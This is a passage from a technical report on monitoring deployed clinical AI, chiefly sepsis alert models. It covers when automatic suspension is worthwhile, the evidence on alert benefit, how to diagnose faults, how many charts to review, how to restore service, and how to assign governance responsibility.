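If C equals one day's benefit and H is ten times B, suspending the system during a two-day investigation is worthwhile above a probability of 13%. If someone on duty can settle the question in an hour, the threshold rises to 71%. If nobody can check for ten hours overnight, it is 25%. Automatic suspension is therefore most useful when no one is available to check.

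### How many alarms reflect a fault

The only usable base rate comes from the Oregon study, in which Kassakian and colleagues confirmed four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months. That is

**4 ÷ 8,300 × 12 = 0.0058 faults per alert-year**

or one fault per rule every 173 years. If a chart gives one false alarm a year and catches every fault, only 0.0058/1.0058 of its alarms are real, which is about one in 174. Suspending at every alarm would then be worthwhile only if H were more than 173 times B.

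This base rate is very uncertain because it comes from only four events. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 0.002 and 0.015. The rate also counts only confirmed faults. If all nine anomalies that the team couldn't explain were faults too, one alarm in 54 would be real.

More importantly, the Oregon alerts were simple rules, and a learned model with many inputs can probably fail in more ways. Mayo Clinic's error log for Control Tower lists at least five faults between 2019 and 2023, about one a year. Some of them would not have changed the flag rate or harmed patients. But if one harmful fault occurred each year, half of the alarms from the same chart would be real.

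### Getting better evidence before suspending

An operator can raise p by demanding more evidence through a stricter limit, a second signal or a human check. The next table starts from a three-sigma chart with one false alarm a year. The stricter limit, 3.64 sigma, gives one false alarm in ten years and is assumed to miss no faults. The second signal could be a rise in missing laboratory results, which is assumed to appear by chance on 5% of days and accompany 70% of faults. The human check is assumed to dismiss 90% of false alarms and recognise 90% of real ones. None of these percentages comes from a study.

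| Condition for suspension | False trips per year | Real trips, at the Oregon fault rate | Real trips, at one fault a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma alarm | 1 | 0.6% | 50% |
| Three-sigma alarm and human check | 0.1 | 5% | 90% |
| Stricter limit | 0.1 | 5% | 91% |
| Three-sigma alarm and second signal | 0.05 | 7% | 93% |
| Stricter limit and human check | 0.01 | 34% | 99% |
| Stricter limit and second signal | 0.005 | 45% | 99% |

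The figures for the second signal are optimistic because a winter surge of infections can change the flag rate and the pattern of laboratory tests at the same time.

A stricter limit also can't filter out lasting changes that aren't faults. Oregon had four confirmed malfunctions and eight expected changes, and Kassakian and colleagues note that the two often looked almost identical in the alert counts. So even with no chance alarms, only a third of the shifts they could classify were malfunctions. A person who can look up planned changes can often tell the difference in minutes. The Oregon data give some support for this, because at least 19% of the graphs the expert picked out by eye showed malfunctions, compared with about 5% of the rules the control charts picked out. But the expert had the whole five-year record, which an operator on duty doesn't have.

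For a modest shift, it is usually better to notify operators first and suspend the system only if they confirm a fault or fail to respond in time. But when the breaker observes a fault directly, such as missing scores, p is close to 1, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

Notifying people works only if they keep paying attention. Nobody seems to have published measurements of alarm fatigue among the operators of clinical AI. The nearest evidence is about clinicians. Kassakian and colleagues cite earlier work showing that clinicians' responses to alerts fall quickly as they see more of them. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* (2026), a position paper, describes clinicians who acknowledge AI alerts and then dismiss them. There are fewer operators than clinicians, and investigating alarms is part of their job, so they may stay more attentive.

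The workload from false alarms is easier to estimate. At the Oregon fault rate and one false alarm per chart per year, spending an hour on each alarm adds up to more than 170 hours for every fault found. An hour may not be enough, because Kassakian and colleagues judged that resolving their nine unexplained anomalies would take too many resources.

### The same calculation for robots

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on two AI models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, a setting where the effect of each intervention could be measured. A monitor watches each attempt at a task and, if it predicts failure, stops the arm and restarts the task. A correct alarm saves the time the robot would have wasted, but a false alarm discards an attempt that would have succeeded.

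Their formula for the highest affordable false-alarm rate has the same structure as the rule for p. If q is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects, s the cost saved per detected failure and k the extra cost of a false alarm, then

**break-even false-alarm rate = q/(1 − q) × ds/k**

For the first robot model, 13.7% of attempts failed. One monitor, which tracked the time since the arm last moved noticeably, caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping a failed attempt that late saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%, about seven times as high. For the second model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%, about 16 times as high. The researchers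 had set both thresholds to give 5% false alarms on earlier data.

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. On the two main test sets, no monitor was demonstrably better than never intervening, although the usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on new data.

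Two results are more encouraging for circuit breakers. Replacing the full reset with a short recovery movement cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but it was still not clearly better than doing nothing. One monitor reduced costs in three of six tests on robots that the researchers had deliberately made less reliable, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed.

The experiment's percentages don't apply to hospitals. Every failure in it was a timeout that lost only time, and the researchers chose to count a reset as ten times the running cost of a typical successful attempt. A faulty sepsis model can harm patients, which is a reason to tolerate more false alarms, but faults in clinical systems are much rarer than the experiment's one in seven attempts, which is a reason to tolerate fewer. Hospitals can still use the method. They should judge a breaker by the result of its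 action, using the false-alarm rate measured on new data, and should expect to tolerate more false alarms if that action is milder than a full stop.

### How much sepsis alerts help

B is large only if the alerts prevent deaths or serious delays. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, mortality was 19% lower with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). For electronic alerts alone, the risk ratio was 0.78. Only one of the 22 studies was randomised. Most of the others compared different periods or groups of patients, so other improvements in sepsis care could explain part of the reduction.

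Randomised trials show a similar average effect, but it isn't statistically significant. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a risk ratio of 0.69 in 30 non-randomised studies and 0.85 in six randomised ones. In *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025) pooled seven randomised studies and found an odds ratio of 0.84. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes earlier on average, which wasn't significant either. They concluded that the evidence is insufficient to recommend screening for sepsis.

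The next table converts these results into deaths prevented per day at the Boston hospitals, which see about 14 patients with sepsis a day. It assumes that 14% of them would die without alerts, which is the overall mortality in the studies that Kim and colleagues pooled.

| Evidence | Effect on mortality (95% interval) | Deaths prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, mixed designs | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91) | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56) |
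| Zhang and colleagues, non-randomised | 0.69 (0.59 to 0.80) | 0.59 (0.38 to 0.79) |
| Zhang and colleagues, randomised | 0.85 (0.61 to 1.17) | 0.29 (−0.33 to 0.75) |
| Ein Alshaeba and colleagues, randomised | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.18) | 0.27 (−0.29 to 0.70) |

A false suspension with no fallback would cause about one extra death every three days by the first estimate, but might cause none by the last two.

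SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, is larger than all the earlier randomised trials combined and comes closest to comparing alerts on with alerts off. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes how the same rule ran on every ward with the alerts hidden at first. Every two months, five more randomly chosen wards began showing them. The rule used breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, without machine learning.

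Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients. In-hospital mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones. After adjustment for ward and period, visible alerts were associated with 15% fewer deaths. Some adjustment was necessary because the wards with visible alerts treated most of their patients later in the pandemic, and 11.8% of those patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of patients in wards with hidden alerts. However, the whole benefit depends on the statistical model. At 415 admissions a day, the alerts would prevent about two deaths daily according to the adjusted result, and none according to the unadjusted result.

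The changes in care were also modest. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14% of patients had a lactate test when staff could see the alert and 10% when they couldn't. *Clostridioides difficile* (a gut infection that often follows antibiotics), new kidney replacement therapy and emergency calls for cardiac arrest were more common with visible alerts. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* attributes these harms to overtreatment. It also estimates from the unadjusted figures that screening 1,000 patients would prevent one death, but this is backwards, because unadjusted mortality was slightly higher when staff could see the alerts.

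### Evidence on machine-learning alerts

There is less evidence on machine-learning alerts. Zhang and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.56 for them, but from only four studies, and the one randomised trial among them had 142 patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of such alerts had measured patient outcomes in real use.

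Two randomised trials with different results illustrate the problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that a machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, although the median time fell by only four minutes. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on septic shock alerts in random order. Early treatment was almost equally common with and without visible alerts (39.0% and 38.9%), and the alerts had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics.

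Non-randomised studies report larger benefits. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* (2024) reports that sepsis deaths at two San Diego emergency departments fell by a relative 17% after the launch of COMPOSER, a deep-learning model. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* examined the first four months of live use of Epic's sepsis model in one health system. Inpatient mortality was 1.21%, compared with 1.82% forecast from earlier patients. At 415 hospitalisations a day, that difference would be 2.5 deaths a day, more than all the sepsis deaths expected at the Boston hospitals, so other changes in care or patients probably contributed.

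*Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients from three English hospital groups and found lower odds of death in each group after the group introduced a screening tool. When the researchers allowed for trends that had already begun, the fall was significant in only two groups.

B may be larger for systems that call for help automatically. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes an observational study of an AI that notifies a hospital's rapid response team when a patient deteriorates. Inpatient mortality was lower with the automatic notifications. If such a system is suspended, nobody calls the team unless a nurse or doctor notices the deterioration.

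### What happens when alerts are switched off

All of these studies measured the effect of turning alerts on. Nobody appears to have directly measured and published the harm to patients when a hospital turns off a clinical AI that staff have come to rely on. The University of Michigan's pause in 2020 could have provided such a measurement, but the published study did not follow the patients afterwards. The harm from turning a system off could be greater than the benefit of turning it on if wards have since given up their own screening, or smaller if the alerts have taught staff to recognise sepsis sooner.

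A large trial may soon reduce the uncertainty about withholding alerts. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* randomly assigned 25,668 patients to no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescribing clinician, or both. The registry entry lists the trial as completed but has no results. The trial mainly measures how soon treatment begins, and its alerts follow a simple rule. Staff also kept receiving alerts about other patients, so their habits might change less than they would in a full suspension.

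A hospital can estimate part of B without switching the system off, by comparing patients whose scores fall just above and just below the alert threshold. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only patients above the threshold have alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that did this for a model of general deterioration, where a high score prompted a meeting between nurse and physician. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care than those just below it. The method can't measure the benefit for the sickest patients, whose scores are far above the threshold.

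Planned outages also provide data, but slowly. A six-hour outage at the Boston hospitals would involve only three or four patients with sepsis, so the hospitals would have to pool data from many outages to detect even a large delay in antibiotics.

### Applying the rule to a sepsis model

The uncertainty about deaths matters less than it first appears, because B and H both depend on the same benefit. Suppose the fallback provides a share f of the benefit of sound alerts, and the faulty alerts still provide a share g. If the benefit of sound alerts is b, then B is (1 − f)b. H is (f − g)b, provided that the extra false alerts do no harm of their own. The benefit b cancels, and the break-even probability becomes

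**B/(B + H) = (1 − f)/(1 − g)**

| Benefit kept by the fallback | Break-even if faulty alerts are useless | Break-even if faulty alerts keep half their benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | Never suspend |
| 50% | 50% | No gain even if the fault is certain |
| 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |

Harm from false alerts, such as needless antibiotics, lowers all of these figures. This harm matters most if b is small. If the alerts prevent hardly any deaths, which is consistent with the randomised trials, a hospital loses little by suspending them at the first reasonable suspicion.

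A good fallback therefore makes automatic suspension much easier to justify. The table also shows why a flood of alerts calls for caution about suspending the system. If specificity falls to 80% but sensitivity stays the same, the model still flags as many patients with sepsis as before, and g stays close to 100% until staff begin to ignore the alerts. In that case, making the alerts less intrusive may be better than hiding them.

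The trip limit of 20.2% on the daily flag rate causes about one false trip in ten years. If manual screening during a suspension keeps half of the alerts' benefit, and a fault makes the alerts useless, the limit is worthwhile when such faults occur more than once in ten years. A learned model with Control Tower's record might well have faults that often, but a rule with Oregon's fault rate would not. Trips caused by surges in case mix also count as false. If one occurs every five years, the limit is justified only if harmful faults occur at least about every three years. A hospital that doesn't know its fault rate can start by having the daily limit notify the operators, with the system suspending itself only if nobody responds within an hour.

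## Finding the cause and restoring service

After an alarm or a trip, the operators need to reach one of three verdicts, because each calls for a different remedy.

| Verdict | Example for a sepsis model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A laboratory changes a unit, so normal results look dangerous to the model | Repair the fault |
| Correct response to changed patients | An influenza season brings more sepsis | Keep the alerts on and tell staff to expect more |
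| Correct response that staff can't absorb | The same season brings more alerts than nurses can answer | Change who receives the alerts or how they appear, or add staff |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. If a hospital retrains a model to compensate for a broken data feed, the model will be wrong again once someone repairs the feed. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, compare using one standard correction for every problem to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

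### The order of checks

Hospital quality teams often sort possible causes with a cause-and-effect diagram, or fishbone, in which the head is the effect and each branch is a category of causes. In their 2022 paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues draw one for a model that predicts low blood pressure. The table lists the branches for a rise in the flag rate from 14% to 21% at the three Boston-area hospitals, in the order operators should check them.

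| Branch | Possible causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Duplicate records, a ward missing from the denominator | Count one day's flagged and eligible patients by hand |
| Data feeds and codes | Late or missing results, new units, renamed drug codes | Compare each important input's typical value, delay and missing share with last month's |
| Software and model | Record system upgrade, new model version, changed threshold | Compare the estimated start date with the change log |
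| Patients | Epidemic, cancelled surgery, transfers from another hospital | Calculate the flag rate within each age group and unit |
| Accuracy | New treatments or a new disease, so the same chart implies a different risk | Review a sample of charts |

The early checks are quick, and the faults they look for can distort the later checks. For example, if creatinine results arrive in the wrong unit, many patients will seem to have kidney failure, and an operator who checked case mix first would conclude that the patients were sicker.

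The investigation starts with the monitor because a counting error can look like a serious fault. If the monitor left one of the three hospitals out of the denominator but still counted that hospital's flagged patients, the rate would appear to rise from 14% to 21%.

### Data feeds, codes and software

Even the codes for a minor field can cause faulty alerts. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the recorded route by which a patient takes a drug. Some caused false alerts and others suppressed correct ones. For laboratory inputs, reagent lots, analysers and sampling procedures can also change, according to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*.

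Some evidence supports checking data feeds before case mix. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one health care organisation for 18 to 24 months, with no change to the models or thresholds. The calibration of the system that predicted sepsis worsened as more inputs went missing (standardised coefficient −0.38) and as data arrived later (−0.27), but had almost no association with patient demographics (−0.04). These associations with calibration don't prove what causes a shift in the flag rate, but missing and late inputs are also easy to check.

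To tell a feed fault from a real change in patients, operators can extract the same patients' data through a second route and rerun the model. If the two sets of scores differ much more than usual, the fault is probably in the first route. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, used this approach at the University of Michigan with a model that predicts *Clostridioides difficile* infection. The live feed delivered data within eight hours, while the research database received it one day to one week later, after more processing.

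One study compared how well an infection-prediction model performed on 26,864 live hospital stays in 2020–21 and on stored data from the year before. The probability that the model ranked an infected patient above an uninfected one was 0.767 live and 0.778 on the stored data. That difference could be chance, but the Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, clearly worsened from 0.163 to 0.189. Extracting the 2020–21 data again from the research database showed that the gap came mainly from the data infrastructure rather than from changes in patients or care, even though the period included the pandemic.

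Software changes can be tested in a similar way, by running the old and new model versions on the same stored inputs. If the old version flags 14% of patients and the new one flags 21%, the new version caused the rise. A change log entry dated close to the rise is weaker evidence, because a large hospital changes some software almost every week.

### Case mix

To check whether a change in case mix explains the shift, the operator applies each group's baseline flag rate to the current mix of patients, which reverses the standardisation used for the baseline. For example, if older patients alone would raise the rate to about 17% but the actual rate is 21%, case mix doesn't explain the remaining difference of about four percentage points.

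*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests the same idea on simulated credit data, measuring how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who don't. When a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, separation fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix gave 20.7%, so the change in mix explained nearly all of the fall. In a second simulation, separation fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but reweighting gave 75.4%, so the mix explained none of the fall. Real cases will seldom be so clear, because reweighting can only adjust for characteristics that the hospital records.

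If outcomes are available, a method called SHIFT can narrow the search further. It tests whether any subgroup has had a large fall in performance and which variables could explain it. An expert still has to confirm the actual cause (*Who experiences large model decay and why?*, 2025).

### Why accuracy is hard to confirm

If the inputs are sound but the patients have changed, the model may no longer be accurate for them. Checking its accuracy means waiting for confirmed outcomes, which arrived 3 to 14 days after the prediction in Kopanitsa's sepsis system. Feng and colleagues suggest also checking predictions against an earlier outcome, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

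The definition of the outcome can also change. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* suggests that sepsis labels based on discharge codes may shift with coding policy, which would make an unchanged model look better or worse. Reviewers should therefore apply one written definition to the charts from both periods, without seeing the model's scores.

Treatment prompted by the alerts can also make a useful model look faulty. If the treatment prevented sepsis in a quarter of the correctly flagged patients, the positive predictive value (PPV) would fall from 14.5% to about 11%.

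Running the model in shadow mode during the suspension reduces this problem, because hidden scores can't prompt treatment. The baseline PPV at the Boston hospitals also comes from shadow mode, so it is comparable with the PPV measured during the suspension. But clinicians still treat patients on their own judgement, and manual screening during the suspension may prompt more treatment than in the baseline period.

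### Monitoring patients who were not treated

While the alerts are on, one option is to check the model only on patients who received standard care without the extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examined when this is valid. Overall accuracy among these patients is misleading because most of them have low predicted risk, and the group changes as clinicians come to trust the model more or less. The researchers instead monitor how often the event occurs among untreated patients with a given predicted risk. This works if either of two assumptions holds:

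- Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The method can also take other recorded characteristics into account.
- Time-constant selection bias allows clinicians to use information that the record lacks, but the resulting bias must stay the same over time.

The second assumption can be written as

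**risk without treatment at score q − event rate among untreated patients at score q = h(q)**

where h(q) doesn't change. Suppose patients with a score of 30% really have a 30% risk, but only 20% of the untreated ones have the event because clinicians recognise and treat the sickest. If the untreated rate later rises to 28%, the true risk has risen to 38%. The constant gap of 10 points cancels out.

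The monitor then applies a form of CUSUM. The simplest version subtracts the expected probability from each untreated patient's outcome (1 or 0). The monitor finds the recent stretch of patients with the largest total of these differences, positive or negative, and raises an alarm if that total exceeds a limit. It sets the limit by simulating outcomes for the same patients with no change in the model's performance.

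In simulations with a target false-alarm probability of 10%, the method gave too many false alarms when the baseline sample was small but came close to the target with larger samples. Clinicians' trust affected detection most when the change in risk was mainly among high-risk patients. If clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few of the affected patients remained untreated, and detection took much longer. When treatment habits changed at the same time as the model's accuracy, which violates the second assumption, the chance of detection fell by 30%.

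The team also tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020, although the chart suggested that the shift had started in May. The possible causes included new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health, but the alarm couldn't show which of them were responsible.

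For sepsis, the method is better suited to periodic audits than to deciding whether to restore alerts after an automatic suspension. It assumes that outcomes are known immediately and that treatment is clearly either given or not. But sepsis labels take days to become available, and patients receive fluids and antibiotics at different times and doses.

### How many charts to review

Dolin and colleagues propose separate hypothesis tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. The data test asks whether the old and new data come from the same distribution. For the performance test, the hospital first chooses τ, the largest loss that it will tolerate. If M₀ and M₁ are the old and new performance, the test compares

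**H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ with H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ**

Separating the data test from the performance test is useful because an influenza season can clearly change the data without making the model perform worse. In their scheme, the performance test follows a significant result on the data test. After a trip, reviewing charts is safer even if the inputs look normal, because a pure concept shift leaves them unchanged.

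Dolin and colleagues treat the number of correct alerts in a sample of flagged patients as binomial. With no tolerated loss, the standard formula for the number of charts needed to detect a fall in PPV from p₀ to p₁ is

**n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²**

The constants give a 5% chance of reporting a fall that hasn't happened and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula assumes that the old PPV is known exactly. If it also comes from a sample, each period needs nearly twice as many charts.

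| Fall in PPV | Possible cause | Charts if the old PPV is known | Charts per period if both are sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% to 12% | A modest loss of specificity | 1,160 | 2,270 |
| 14.5% to 9.6% | Specificity falls to 80% | 285 | 545 |
| 14.5% to 7.3% | Sensitivity halves, specificity slips to 86.5% | 120 | 230 |

The fault in the last row halves PPV but barely changes the flag rate. A review of 120 charts, about two days' worth of flagged patients, would probably detect it. Reviewing 50 charts isn't enough, because it would detect even a drop this large only about 29% of the time.

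If the hospitals accept a fall of two points, they need to review about 750 charts instead of 285 to show that a fall to 9.6% exceeds that margin. At ten minutes a chart, the review takes about 125 hours instead of 48.

A fall in PPV doesn't prove that the model has become worse. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a US Veterans Health Administration score that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days. They counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, so the flagged share couldn't change. PPV fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 540 charts.

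PPV equals prevalence × sensitivity ÷ flag rate. In the veterans' data, the flag rate was fixed and sensitivity stayed near 48%, while prevalence fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That drop accounts for nearly all of the fall in PPV. Consistent with this, Kolla and colleagues found that retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

Reviewers therefore also need to check unflagged patients. If the sepsis model's sensitivity halved, the share of unflagged patients with sepsis would rise from about 1.5% to 2.6%, and reviewers would need to read about 820 charts to detect that rise. An operator can save work by reviewing the flagged charts first and reading the unflagged ones only if PPV has fallen or the cause is still unclear.

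### Alerts that work as designed but don't suit the staff

Mayo Clinic's experience in 2023 shows why an investigation should continue even after the software is found to work correctly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a three-step process that a small team applied to about 1,500 alerts from January to June of that year. The team screened the alerts by plotting how often clinicians overrode them, worked with a panel of more than 30 experts to identify problems, and then chose corrections with the people who ran the alerts.

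Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had stable counts, while three had risen sharply. One of those three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the recorded infection. Its count rose in April 2023, mostly at one site, and it came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts.

The expert panel wasn't familiar with this alert, so the team interviewed two groups. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. Clinical and operational staff pointed out that Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The alert had been meant for infection-control administrators, but it now interrupted bedside nurses, who felt the task was outside their role. Many of the nurses were also new to the job.

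The alert was working as designed, although the study calls the problem a malfunction. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting them. The study gives no alert counts after a redesign and did not measure long-term effects on alert fatigue or patients, so it supports the method of investigation better than the recommended change.

### Repairing or recalibrating the system

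The repair should match the cause, such as a new mapping for a wrong code or a rollback for a faulty version. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option after the investigation rather than an automatic response.

If prevalence has changed but patients with and without sepsis look the same as before, the hospital can adjust predicted risks without retraining:

**new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]**

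Here π₀ and π₁ are the old and new prevalence. If prevalence doubles from 3.3% to 6.6%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.07, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 19%. More patients will then cross a fixed threshold, so staff need to be ready for more alerts.

If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, the hospital can recalibrate the scores, revise the model with a few extra variables, or refit it completely. Feng and colleagues note in the quality-improvement paper that larger updates can correct more complex shifts but are more likely to fit noise, and that simple updates often work well with the limited data hospitals have. A hospital with a commercial model may have to ask the vendor for any of these changes.

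### Returning to live use

Before anyone sees new alerts, the operator replays two periods of stored data through the repaired system. For the faulty period, the flag rate should return to the level expected for those patients. For a normal period before the fault, the flags should nearly match the original ones, unless the repair was meant to change them. An unexpected difference suggests the repair has introduced a new fault.

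The system then runs on live data in shadow mode. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the length of this silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. At the Boston hospitals, a week is long enough to check the flag rate. A week also includes about 96 patients with sepsis, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, but confirming those cases could take another two weeks. The longer wait is justified for a new model version or an unexplained shift, but after a clearly understood feed fault it would keep useful alerts off for little gain.

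The operator should restore the alerts on one unit first. One unit has too few patients to test accuracy, but it is enough to check whether the alerts reach the right people, display the right text and disappear when they should. If staff there can handle the workload, the operator restores the alerts on the other units, with approval from whoever is responsible for the system. The monitor also needs a new baseline if the repair has changed the normal flag rate.

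The hospital still has to find the patients affected by the fault. The replay identifies patients whom only the faulty system flagged, who may be receiving antibiotics they don't need, and patients whom only the repaired system flags, who may have untreated sepsis. Clinicians should start with patients in the second group who are still in hospital, and they can do this before the alerts return. The review has to go back to the estimated start of the fault rather than the date of the alarm. For a slow failure like the amiodarone reminder, that could mean reviewing more than three years of records.

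## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

Even with an automatic circuit breaker, people have to choose the metric and keep its baseline up to date, answer the alarm, suspend the system when the breaker hasn't acted, and decide when to restore it. In many hospitals nobody has clearly taken on these jobs. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts, who described monitoring as mostly improvised. One recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense.

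### Dividing the decisions

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that the team running each tool include a business owner, who knows the clinical work the tool affects, and a technology owner, who knows the tool itself. A hospital that buys a tool still needs its own technology owner, and some hospitals appoint a member of the IT staff. A separate governance team oversees the owners and, if possible, includes none of them. This separation matters most in decisions to restore a suspended system, because the people who introduced or repaired it may be too eager to switch it back on.

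The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes hospitals that give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. One of its examples shows why clinicians should help choose the metric. A model that predicts readmission for heart failure had passed the usual test of how well it ranked patients. When the oversight committee then asked how often the model's flags were correct, most turned out to be wrong.

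When several people share ownership of a model, each can assume that another has answered an alarm, especially at night. A template from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) assigns each model a single steward, overseen by a board. An alarm should likewise go to one person on duty. The table shows one way to divide the work for a purchased sepsis model.

| Decision | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
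| Metric and baseline | The clinical owner chooses what to count, and a data scientist maintains the baseline | Announces new versions before release |
| Alarm | One operator on duty investigates | Answers technical questions within an agreed time |
| Suspension | The circuit breaker or the senior physician on duty acts | Provides a switch that the hospital controls |
| Restoration | Operators and a senior physician start a limited trial, and the governance team approves the full return | Supplies test results for the repaired version |

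The hospital should settle the vendor's side before it buys the model, while it still has bargaining power.

### A monitoring plan with names and dates

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring framework used at Stanford Health Care. The framework covers three aspects of a system: integrity (it runs without errors), performance (it stays accurate as patients and care change), and impact (it still benefits clinicians and patients). For each metric, a monitoring plan specifies when to review it, who must act when it changes, and what that person should do.

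Below is an illustrative plan in that format for the sepsis model at the three Boston-area hospitals, using the limits from the earlier calculations.

| Aspect | Metric | Review | Responsible person | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of eligible patients with a recent score | Every 15 minutes, automatically | Operator on duty | Start manual screening and trace the feed |
| Integrity | Model version and threshold | At each scoring run, automatically | Technology owner | Return to the approved version |
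| Performance | Flag rate | Daily | Data scientist, or operator on duty at weekends | Investigate the same day; confirm that the breaker has acted if the rate is above 20.2% |
| Performance | Share of correct alerts in 120 charts | Every three months | Clinical owner | Review unflagged charts if the share has fallen sharply |
| Impact | Time from alert to antibiotics, share of alerts dismissed | Every six months | Clinical owner and governance team | Change who receives the alerts, or retire the model |

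The last row covers a model that runs without faults for years but doesn't help anyone. No flag-rate monitor can detect this problem, and the right response is to retire the model.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes effort and money that some health systems lack, and that departments often disagree about what counts as success. Monitoring plans also go out of date when people change jobs. Joyce and colleagues recommend reassigning responsibility whenever an owner leaves, and keeping a searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools that lists who is accountable for each.

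### Reporting AI safety events

Hospitals' existing systems for reporting patient safety events depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. Patients and families often notice first, but Joyce and colleagues point out that patients usually can't see the AI, so they rarely report its errors or mention it in a report about something else. Clinicians can also miss the AI's role, particularly if a software update has added it to a familiar tool.

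Duke Health added an AI flag to its ordinary reporting form instead of building a separate system. When someone files a flagged report, a clinical reviewer, a member of the AI governance team, and the tool's clinical owner and model owner join the usual review. The reviewer records the severity, root cause and remedy, even when nobody was harmed. Complaints about usability or fairness go into a second database. Dashboards show the rate of events by tool, place and severity.

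The white paper draws on a workshop and interviews, and it gives no figures on how many more events the flag has uncovered. The flag also does little to reveal missing alerts, because clinicians seldom notice them. A hospital can partly close this gap by having the circuit breaker automatically file a report each time it trips. If the breaker stopped the faulty alerts before they harmed anyone, the report would record a near miss.

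### How many hospitals monitor, and what it takes

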